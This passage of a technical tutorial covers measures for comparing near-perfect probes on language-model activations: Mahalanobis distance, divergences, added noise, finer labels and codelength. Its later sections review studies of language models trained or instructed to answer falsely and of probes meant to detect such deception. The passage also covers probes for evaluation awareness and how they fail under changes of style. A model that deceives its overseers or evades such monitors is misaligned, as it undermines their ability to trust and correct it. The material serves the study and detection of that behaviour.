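| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unchanged |
| Symmetrised KL divergence | Infinite | Infinite | Unchanged |
| d′ | 6.9 | 346 | Unchanged |
| Margin (width of the empty gap) | 1 | 99 | Doubles |
| Wasserstein distance between the classes | 2 | 100 | Doubles |

**d′ and Mahalanobis distance.** The Mahalanobis distance extends d′ from a probe's scores to whole activation vectors:

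d² = (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean vectors of the two classes, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. The result is the largest d′ that any linear score can reach. It doesn't change under rescaling or any other invertible linear map of the activations.

Sampling error makes the ordinary estimate of d² too large. With n examples per class and D activations per vector, it adds about 2D/n, even if Σ is known exactly. For 4,096 activations and 200 examples per class, that is about 41, so two identical classes would appear to be about 6.4 standard deviations apart.

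The usual correction is to split the data into halves A and B and multiply the difference between the means in one half by the difference in the other:

d² = (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ_A Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)_B

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. *Representational models*, a paper on methods for analysing brain activity, explains that this cross-validated estimate is unbiased if the covariance is correct. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that the estimates scatter evenly around zero when the true distance is zero. Some estimates will therefore be negative.

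Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three people before and after an arm amputation and trained a decoder to tell which finger each person was moving, or trying to move once the hand was gone. They added this distance because decoding was close to 100%. The ceiling affected only part of the data, since decoders trained on scans from before the amputation and tested on scans from after it, or the reverse, averaged 67% to 90%. They computed each half of the formula from a different session, so a difference between fingers counted only if it was present in both. The differences persisted across the amputation in all three people.

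Estimating Σ is the hard part for a language model, because the estimated matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activations. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* regularises the covariance of neural recordings, which makes it invertible but adds some bias. Computing d′ from a trained probe's scores avoids the problem, but the result then depends on how good the probe is.

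Aiersilan reports a simpler "separation ratio", the distance between the class means divided by the within-class spread. If that spread is measured across all directions at once, the ratio can be small even when a probe separates the classes easily. With 4,096 activations, each with a spread of 1, the total spread is 64, so two classes with a d′ of 8 would have a ratio of 0.125.

These distances also don't reflect any difference between the classes beyond their means and spread. In the earlier example of a label that is "true" when exactly one of two neurons is on, the class means coincide and d is zero. Rare outliers have little effect on them. If one example in a thousand lies among the wrong class, d′ falls only from 12 to 11.2, but the error rate is at least 0.001.

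The **symmetrised KL divergence**, KL(p₁‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖p₁), compares the two classes with each other instead of with their average. For bell curves of equal width, it equals d′² in nats, so separations of 8 and 12 give 64 and 144. If a probe's probabilities are correct, the divergence also equals the difference between the two classes' average log-odds, ln(q/(1−q)), where q is the probability of "true". An overconfident probe inflates that difference, because multiplying its weights by ten multiplies the log-odds by ten. The true divergence is infinite whenever the classes don't overlap, so it can't compare two layers where this happens.

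**Margin at fixed weight size.** Margins are comparable between layers only if the weight vector has a fixed length and the activations have a common scale, as shown in the discussion of Theorem 1 of Choi and colleagues. With a length of 1, the margin is the width of the empty gap between the classes. It depends entirely on the most extreme examples, so a single wrong label can remove it, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. For two bell curves with a d′ of 8, the expected gap is about 3.0 standard deviations with 100 examples per class but only 0.3 with 10,000. Layers therefore need to be compared using the same number of examples.

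**Wasserstein dependency measure.** The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, used it to define an alternative to mutual information:

I_W(Y;H) = W( p(y,h), p(y)·p(h) )

Mutual information compares the same two distributions, the true pairs and the shuffled pairs, but uses KL divergence. KL divergence ignores how far apart the vectors are, and Ozair and colleagues argue that this lets an encoder satisfy it by exaggerating one small difference. To calculate their measure, they rewrite it as

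largest value of (average of f over true pairs − average of f over shuffled pairs)

for functions f that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The function f has the same role as a critic in MINE, but the limit on its slope prevents it from exaggerating small differences.

I_W depends on the choice of distance, and Ozair and colleagues use Euclidean distance in all their experiments. With a true-or-false label, that choice must include a distance c between the two labels, which can bring back a ceiling. For balanced classes, I_W can't exceed c/2, because changing half of the labels is enough to turn the true pairs into shuffled ones. If c is very large, I_W is half of the Wasserstein distance between the two classes, so it is simpler to compute that distance directly. For the scores of a probe that separates the classes, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the two class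 means, which is d′ without the division by the spread.

The training objective that Ozair and colleagues recommend isn't suitable for separating these representations, because it is a lower bound on the InfoNCE objective and so can't exceed the log of the batch size either. They caution that their way of limiting the slope of f may not work well on complex tasks.

### Adding noise

Random noise can bring a saturated measurement back into the range where mutual information varies. The researcher adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every activation, trains a new probe on the noisy vectors and measures the information again. If the within-class spread is 1 in every direction,

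d′ with noise = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

With σ = √15, the divisor is 4, so separations of 8 and 12 become 2 and 3. The table shows the information in the probe's yes-or-no answers at several noise levels.

| Noise σ | d′ at the two layers | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits | Difference, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 12 | 0.9995 | 0.99999997 | 0.0005 |
| √3 | 4 and 6 | 0.843 | 0.985 | 0.142 |
| √15 | 2 and 3 | 0.369 | 0.646 | 0.277 |
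| √63 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.109 | 0.228 | 0.119 |

At σ = √15, the probes make errors on 16% and 7% of items, a difference that 500 test items are enough to detect. The difference shrinks if the noise is too weak or too strong, so it is better to report a curve over several noise levels than a single value.

Adding noise makes the information in a probe's answers depend on every example's distance from the boundary, rather than only on the examples near it. For a linear probe with a weight vector of length 1, the noise pushes an example that lies a distance r inside its own side across the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging this probability over the test set requires no random numbers, but it measures only how robust the original probe is. The noisy vectors may contain more information than that probe extracts, because a probe trained on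 them can use a different direction.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) support the idea that noise makes mutual information depend on geometry in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They analyse wide networks with weakly noisy neurons and find that information about the category is highest when the network stretches the space near category boundaries and compresses it elsewhere. Stretching helps near boundaries because a small disturbance is most likely to change the apparent category there. Their analysis assumes that the categories overlap. If a wide empty gap separates them, weak noise has almost no effect, and the researcher needs noise comparable in size to the gap.

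The result depends on the scale of the activations, since doubling them has the same effect as halving σ. It also depends on which directions encode the label. Suppose one layer encodes it in a direction with a within-class spread of 1 and another in a direction with a spread of 0.1, and both have a d′ of 8. Noise with σ = √15 reduces the first d′ to 2 and the second to 0.2. This is sensible if the goal is to measure how well each layer withstands a disturbance of that size. Otherwise, matching the noise to the within-class covariance treats the two layers equally. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, however, the result then depends only on the Mahalanobis distance between them, so adding noise provides no further information.

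### Finer labels

Splitting the label into more classes raises the ceiling itself. If each fine label belongs to one coarse label, then

H(fine) = H(coarse) + H(fine | coarse)

I(fine;H) = I(coarse;H) + I(fine;H | coarse)

Suppose a researcher divides true and false statements by whether they concern a date, a place, a person or a number. If the resulting eight classes are equally common, the label entropy rises from 1 bit to 3 bits. A layer that encodes all eight classes then scores 3 bits and one that encodes only the truth value scores 1 bit, although both would score 1 bit on the original true/false label.

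Some established tasks already have many labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes a task with 66 labels, which is to name the role of a phrase in an event, such as who did something to whom. Mutual information with those labels can be at most 6.04 bits, compared with 1 bit for a two-label task in the same paper, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

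The extra information comes from differences within the original classes, so it may have little to do with how well a layer separates them. The layer that scores 1 bit in the example might keep true and false statements much further apart than the layer that scores 3 bits. A graded version of the same property is usually better than an unrelated subdivision. If a probe tests whether a number is above 32, the finer label could be the number itself. With 64 equally common numbers, the limit rises from 1 bit to 6 bits.

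The researcher should train a new probe on the finer labels, because a two-class probe isn't trained to order the examples within a class. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones and calculates both its AUROC on the two types of prompt and the mutual information between its score and a judge's graded score for each prompt. The mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats (0.06 bits) at every layer of all six models. The paper rightly calls the two measurements "not redundant", since a probe can separate two groups without predicting differences within them.

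### Codelength

A probe may need a few dozen examples to learn a label from one layer and thousands to learn it from another, even if it eventually reaches the same score on both. Codelength accounts for this difference in the number of examples needed. Voita and Titov explain codelength as a communication problem in which two people have the same activation vectors, but only one knows the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible.

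1. The two people agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure.
2. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block without a model. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the agreed probe on the labels sent so far, and so obtain identical probes.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits.
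5. They train the probe again on everything sent so far and repeat until the receiver has all the labels.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

codelength = t₁·log₂ K + sum of log₂(1/q) over all later labels

This is called the online or prequential code. The researcher can compute its length by training the probes and adding up the losses, without sending anything. Voita and Titov train on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50%, each time measuring the loss on the next block. Retraining after every label would be more exact, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that researchers typically use larger blocks to save computation.

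Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which every word has a fixed random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
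| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode because the probe needed more data to learn them. On the real tags, accuracy at layers 1 and 2 differed by only 0.2 percentage points, while the codelength was 20% higher at layer 2. Which of these two layers was more accurate depended on the random seed, but their ranking by codelength stayed the same.

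They also tried ten probe designs. The codelength of the real tags ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits at layer 1 and from 107 to 116 at layer 2, so the ranges didn't overlap. Accuracy was also higher at layer 1 in all ten designs, but by less than one point. The codelength of the random tags varied more. At layer 0 it ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits, so only the ranking is robust there.

Voita and Titov also computed a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It gave 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 103 for layer 2, ranking the layers in the same order as the online code. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes both codes as standard. The online code is easier to implement because it uses an ordinary probe.

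An idealised case shows how codelength separates two layers near the ceiling. A probe at each layer predicts 10,000 labels with two equally common values. It predicts at chance until it has seen enough examples, so each label takes 1 bit, and after that each label takes 0.001 bit. If the probe needs 50 examples at one layer and 2,000 at the other, the codelengths are about 60 bits and 2,008 bits.

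| | Fast layer | Slow layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent before the probe has learned | 50 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Remaining labels, at 0.001 bit each | 10 bits | 8 bits |
| Codelength | 60 bits | 2,008 bits |
| Cross-entropy bound after training | 0.999 bit | 0.999 bit |

With Voita and Titov's block sizes, the totals would be about 90 and 2,508 bits, because the fast probe would take effect only after 80 labels had been sent and the slow one only after 2,500.

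A probe needs fewer training examples when the classes are farther apart. For example, a simple probe might place its boundary halfway between the two class means, using vectors of 4,096 activations that each have a within-class spread of 1. With ten training examples per class, its estimates of the means are imprecise, and it misclassifies about 15% of new examples if the separation d′ is 8 but only about 1% if d′ is 12. With unlimited training data, it would make almost no errors at either separation.

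### Surplus description length

Codelength depends on the size of the dataset. In the idealised case, the slow layer's code is 33 times as long as the fast layer's with 10,000 labels, and only 19% longer with 10 million (about 12,000 bits versus 10,050). The ranking stays the same here because the probes eventually reach the same loss, but it can reverse if their final losses differ.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) made this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Accuracy and held-out loss describe the probe at one point on that curve. Mutual information depends on the curve's limit with unlimited data, and codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

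One of their theoretical examples compares a noisy copy of the label with raw data that determines the label through a hidden rule. The raw data are strings of random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. If the copy is wrong 5% of the time, each label takes 0.286 bits to encode from it, however much data there is. With raw strings of 1,000 bits, a suitable algorithm can learn the rule from slightly more than 1,000 examples, after which further labels take no bits to encode. The total codelength is therefore shorter with the noisy copy for datasets of up to about 3,500 labels, and shorter with the raw data for larger ones.

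The same thing happened with real data when Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. The values in the table are in nats.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Codelength, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Loss per label after training on 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.1 | More than 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

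Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels and by far the longest with the full dataset. The last row gives the alternative that Whitney and colleagues propose. The researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, then adds up only the loss above it:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Once the loss stays below ε, additional data no longer change the total. If the loss never reaches ε, the result is only a lower limit, as at layer 0. The measure also separates the two better layers more clearly. The value for layer 2 is 2.6 times that for layer 1, compared with 1.24 times for codelength.

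In the idealised case with ε = 0.01 bit, any dataset of more than 2,000 labels gives a surplus of 49.5 bits for the fast layer and 1,980 bits for the slow one. With only 1,000 labels, the researcher would report "more than 990 bits" for the slow layer. Whitney and colleagues also suggest a simpler measure, the number of examples the probe needs to reach ε, which is 50 for the fast layer and 2,000 for the slow one.

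If ε is lower than the uncertainty that remains when the whole input is known, the surplus is infinite for every layer. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing ε by subtracting the loss that the trained model actually reaches on test data:

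excess description length = codelength − n · final test loss

They developed it to study how much a language model learns from fine-tuning, but the formula also works for a probe. In the idealised case, it gives 50 and 1,998 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level, and interprets that area as the length of a description of the learned model.

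Excess description length can be misleading on its own. A layer that contains no information about the label also scores about zero, because the probe learns nothing and its loss stays at its final level throughout. The measure is therefore useful for comparing layers only if their final losses are similar, as they are near the ceiling. It also varies with the order of the examples, so Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders.

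All these learning measures depend on the probe and how it is trained, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge for their own. For example, a probe trained by gradient descent may learn faster from a layer with larger activations, so faster learning is weak evidence that the layer separates the classes better. Standardising the activations and using the same training procedure for every layer reduces this problem.

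### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Depends on the scale of the activations? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much uncertainty about the label is left? | Gap on a log scale | No | Small gaps need very large test sets, and wrong labels set a floor |
| How far apart are the class means, relative to the spread? | d′ or cross-validated Mahalanobis distance | No | They miss differences that don't affect the means, and the covariance is hard to estimate |
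| How different are the two distributions as a whole? | Symmetrised KL divergence | No | It is infinite if the classes don't overlap |
| How far apart are the classes in absolute terms? | Wasserstein distance between the classes | Yes | It requires a choice of distance and a common scale |
| How close do the nearest examples of the two classes come? | Margin at fixed weight length | Yes | It shrinks as the dataset grows, and one wrong label can remove it |
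| How much disturbance can the encoding withstand? | Information at several noise levels | Yes, unless the noise follows the spread | The result depends on the size and shape of the noise |
| Does the layer distinguish cases within each class? | Finer labels | No | They may measure a different property |
| How much data does a probe need to learn the label? | Surplus description length, or excess description length if the final losses are similar | Often, through training | The result depends on the probe and its training |

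## Reading near-perfect probe scores in language models

Several papers from 2026 report probes that separate two classes almost perfectly in a language model's activations. The papers give AUROC and accuracy rather than mutual information in bits, but they usually include enough detail to work out roughly what a mutual information estimate would have been and whether it could have ranked anything.

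### A plateau on synthetic statements

Aiersilan probed three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to store each weight in 4 bits. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, about half of them true and half false. The synthetic dataset contained statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris" or "Berlin". The table gives the range of scores across the three models for a linear probe at its best layer.

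| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic statements | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.913 to 0.963 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions, with a passage that contains the facts) | 0.997 to 0.998 | 0.967 to 0.979 |
| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 0.921 to 0.960 | 0.821 to 0.900 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.904 to 0.915 | 0.800 to 0.825 |

These scores are enough to rank some of the datasets, but not to rank the models on the synthetic set. TruthfulQA scored about 0.09 below the synthetic set for every model, so its answers are harder for a linear probe to classify. The synthetic set's 80 test statements form only about 1,600 pairs of a true and a false statement, so the difference between 0.998 and 1.000 is about three misordered pairs.

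The plateau also doesn't help in choosing a layer. Aiersilan trained both a linear probe and a small neural network at every layer. On TruthfulQA and FEVER, the best layers for the two kinds of probe were never more than one layer apart. On the two saturated datasets, they were up to six apart. For Llama on the synthetic set, the linear probe did best at layer 32 and the neural network at layer 28, and Aiersilan calls the choice of peak there arbitrary. The plateau shows only that probes score higher at these layers than at the early ones.

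Accuracy was lower on the synthetic set than on HaluEval, although AUROC was at least as high. For Llama, the linear probe ranked every true statement above every false one but was right only 93.3% of the time, with about 16 errors in 240 predictions over three runs. With a perfect ranking, all the errors in a run must be of the same kind, and the published F1 score (which combines precision and recall) implies that they were false statements labelled as true. The probe's yes-or-no answers therefore contain about 0.70 bit of information about the label, while a better threshold would have given the full 1 bit on the same test items. Aiersilan doesn't report the log loss, which would have shown how much of the missing information could be recovered by calibration.

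The synthetic set may also contain repeats. It has 200 true statements but draws on only 78 facts, each with one right answer. Unless the wording varied, many true statements must occur more than once, and a random split would put copies of the same statement in both training and test data. Splitting the data by fact would prevent this overlap.

On HaluEval, Aiersilan also measured the entropy of the model's attention, meaning how widely the last token of the answer spreads its attention over the earlier text. In the first block of the network, this measure alone separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The suggested explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But attention entropy also tends to rise with the length of the text, so the measure might separate the answers because the false ones are longer.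 A baseline that uses only the text would help to decide between these explanations.

### A perfectly inverted score

An AUROC near 0 can be as informative as one near 1. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied models that answer a yes-or-no question truthfully in some contexts and falsely in others. One version of Google's Gemma-2-9B learned this behaviour from rewards and answered falsely every time the context called for it. Jayabahu trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict the true answer, using only truthful contexts. In the other contexts, its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

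A probe trained on both kinds of context had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test activations, which is evidence that the model had neither hidden the truth nor stopped representing it.

In truthful contexts, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same, so the training labels can't determine which one the probe learns to predict. In the other contexts they are opposites, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer ranks the examples in exactly the wrong order. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. When the two answers are opposites, the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

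The comparison between the two probes isn't entirely fair, because the one trained on both contexts had about 700 examples and the other had about 350. The comparison shows that a linear probe can recover the true answer, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

Mutual information ignores class names, so a probe that gets every label backwards still scores the full 1 bit. Specifying which name goes with which probe output takes one bit for the whole dataset, or less than 0.007 bit for each of the roughly 150 test examples here. With 17 part-of-speech tags, there are 17! ways to assign the names, so specifying the assignment takes about 48 bits in total, which is negligible for a large corpus.

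Mutual information can fail to show that a probe's ranking has reversed when a researcher tracks a model through training. Jayabahu followed three copies of Llama-3.1-8B as they gave more false answers in contexts that called for them. A probe trained on truthful contexts kept an AUROC of 1.000 while the share of false answers rose from below 0.08 to at least 0.90. In one run, the AUROC fell from 0.828 at a share of 0.959 to 0.372 at a share of 0.964, and it eventually reached 0.000. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the information in the probe's yes-or-no answers falls from 1 bit to 0.19 and then 0.02, before returning to 1. A plot in bits would show a brief dip between two equal values, although the ranking had reversed. Probes at a middle layer kept an accuracy of at least 0.86 in all three runs.

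The log loss of a fixed probe reveals the inversion. Suppose the two answers are equally common, and a probe always gives 99% probability to the answer it favours.

| Measure | Probe is always right | Probe is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0 |
| I(Y;Ŷ) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| H(Y) − log loss, probe unchanged | 0.986 bit | −5.64 bits |
| H(Y) − log loss, after temperature scaling on the new contexts | 1 bit | 0 bits |
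| H(Y) − log loss, after Platt scaling on the new contexts | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A probe that guessed at random with the same confidence would score −2.33 bits, so a value near −5.6 means the probe is systematically wrong.

The last two rows show how calibration can hide this. Temperature scaling can't reverse the scores, so at best it flattens all of an inverted probe's probabilities to 50%. Platt scaling can multiply the scores by a negative number, which reverses the probe and hides the inversion completely. To detect inversion, a researcher should therefore calibrate the probe on the kind of context it was trained on and leave it unchanged afterwards. Jayabahu reports AUROC but no log loss, so the actual losses of these probes are unknown.

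Pooling the contexts also reveals the inversion in the mutual information. Suppose half of the test examples come from truthful contexts and half from contexts that prescribe the wrong answer. A probe that follows the prescribed answer is right in the first half and wrong in the second, so its answers carry 1 bit of information about the truth within each half but 0 bits overall. The answers of a probe that follows the truth carry 1 bit within each half and overall.

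### New probe or fixed probe

Training a new probe for every condition can create differences that don't come from the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 wordings of the instruction to answer falsely. Probes trained separately for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the probe trained for it scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same examples, even though both had classified held-out truthful examples without an error.

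However, a fixed probe isn't always better. In these experiments the prompt stated the true answer, so a probe might only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore added a version in which the model had to infer the answer. There, a fixed probe from the original task fell to an AUROC of 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

The version with inference also shows usable information growing with depth. The answer depended on which of two quantities was larger and on whether the rule was to pick the larger or the smaller. Neither fact alone reveals the answer, much as in the earlier two-neuron example. On a Gemma model instructed to answer falsely, linear probes recovered both facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but probes for the answer were at chance at those layers and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The text determines the answer, so I(Y;H) should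 be about 1 bit at all these layers, while the information that a linear probe can use rose from about 0 to about 1 bit.

### When the style or the dataset changes

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) asked for honest or deliberately false answers. On 400 test examples of the same kind as the training data, the probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000.

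Kumar then added one sentence to the system prompt that asked for a style, such as a pirate's, a small child's or a robot's. Averaged over eight styles, AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the middle two, and 0.485 for the largest. If the scores are normally distributed, even the highest of these, 0.759, corresponds to only about 0.11 bit of information in the probe's yes-or-no answers.

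Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the failure. The size of the improvement is not entirely clear, because in this second experiment the probes trained without the added styles already averaged 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four styles.

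For the largest model, Kumar attributes the discrepancy to a change of layer, from 27 to 34. If that is right, layers with nearly equal scores on the original data can generalize very differently. Every layer in the last two-thirds of that network had an AUROC above 0.996 on the original data, but under the eight styles the probe at layer 27 averaged 0.485 and the one at layer 34 averaged 0.918. However, the 4-billion model shows a similar discrepancy with no explanation, so something else may also have changed between the experiments.

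Changing the dataset reduced probe performance as much as changing the style did. Kumar used two more datasets, one in which the model plays a deceptive character and one in which its answer contradicts what it appears to believe. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

| Training data | Factual questions | Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
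| Roleplay | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

All three probes are at the ceiling on their own data, and nothing in those scores predicts the rest of the table. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause, since retraining each probe at the best layer for the target dataset didn't help on average. (The starting average that Kumar gives for this check, 0.602, doesn't match the table, whose six transfer scores average 0.418.)

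Two of these transfers are also strongly inverted, meaning the probe ranks most pairs backwards, which makes bits a poor way to compare the transfers. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.147 corresponds to 0.22 bit and an AUROC of 0.774 to 0.12 bit. The inverted probe therefore has the higher mutual information, even though the other probe ranks most pairs correctly.

Between 29% and 41% of the responses that Kumar labels deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. The probes scored about as well on those examples as on real lies (0.998 and 1.000 for the largest model), so they detect the instruction to lie rather than whether the model lied.

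In the largest model, a check found 61.6% of the answers under that instruction to be false. If every answer under the honest instruction were correct, a probe that captured the full 1 bit about the instruction would capture only 0.41 of the possible 0.89 bits about whether the answer is false. A text-only baseline scored close to 0.5, but its input evidently left out the system prompt, which completely determines the label.

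### Information the model encodes and information it uses

Even if the true mutual information is 1 bit, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. I(Y;H) depends only on the labels and the activations, not on the model's output. A neuron could encode the label perfectly while every later layer gives it a weight of zero, and the mutual information would still be 1 bit.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a large gap between what probes can extract and what models express. They labelled user requests by three binary properties, such as whether answering requires outside information. The eight combinations were equally common, so the label entropy is 3 bits. They trained linear probes on four models' activations from just before each reply began, and also asked the models to classify the requests in words. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1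 8B, with the minimum information that Fano's inequality guarantees for eight equally common classes.

| Method | All three properties right | Guaranteed information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 94.0% | 2.5 |
| Best text-only classifier | 86.0% | 2.0 |
| The model's own answer | 68.0% | 1.2 |

The probes were right and the model's answer was wrong in 29.6% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model saw four examples in its prompt. Much of the information is available from the wording alone. When Choo and colleagues wrote requests with misleading wording, the probes for the four models got all three properties right only 58% to 62% of the time. Choo and colleagues say that only intervening on the activations could show whether the models use this information to choose tools.

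Such an intervention changes the encoded value and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it. A convincing version has four steps.

1. For each example, change the activations so that they encode the opposite label, and alter as little else as possible.
2. Train a new probe on the changed activations to confirm that the encoded label really has changed.
3. Check that the model's answer changes in the direction that the new label predicts, for both values of the label.
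4. Repeat with a random change of the same size, which should have much less effect.

Jayabahu tried two simpler interventions, and their problems show why these steps matter. One was to add the probe's weight vector to the activations to try to make the model's answers truthful. In the Gemma model trained with rewards, adding the vector of the better truth probe (the one trained on both contexts) made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation vector.

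In a Gemma model that answered falsely only because of its instructions, pushes along the same probe's vector moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, counting only questions that had the same true answer out of the two possible ones. Pushes along the vector of the probe trained on truthful contexts alone moved that share between 16% and 93%. The vector of the probe that predicted the truth better therefore had less effect on the model's behaviour. Even the larger effect doesn't prove that the model uses a representation of the truth, because each push was the same for every question and could have favoured one answer whatever the truth was.

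The other intervention deleted the probe's direction from the activations. The model's behaviour didn't change, but the information was still there, since a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the true answer with an AUROC of 1.000. Deleting two, four or eight directions at layer 32 lowered the new probe's score to about 0.6, still slightly above the score with shuffled labels. Jayabahu rightly draws no conclusion from these tests about whether the model uses the information.

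### What to report

A near-perfect score is much easier to judge if the paper reports seven facts about it. The last column lists them for the linear probe that Aiersilan trained on Llama's activations for the synthetic statements.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which mutual information, and how it was estimated | I(Y;Ŷ) from the confusion matrix, about 0.70 bit |
| Label entropy | The maximum possible value, for the test set's mix of labels | 1 bit |
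| Probe family | The kind of probe, the layer and how the researcher chose it, and whether the probe is new or fixed | Linear, layer 32, the layer with the highest AUROC; new for this dataset |
| Sample sizes | Training, validation and test examples, and how many are independent | 280, 40 and 80 statements, from 78 facts |
| Test errors | The number of each kind | About 16 in 240 predictions over three runs, all false statements labelled as true |
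| Baseline | The score from the text alone or another simple input | None from the text alone |
| Second measure | One that still varies near the ceiling, or a test on different data | AUROC of 1.00, which is itself saturated |
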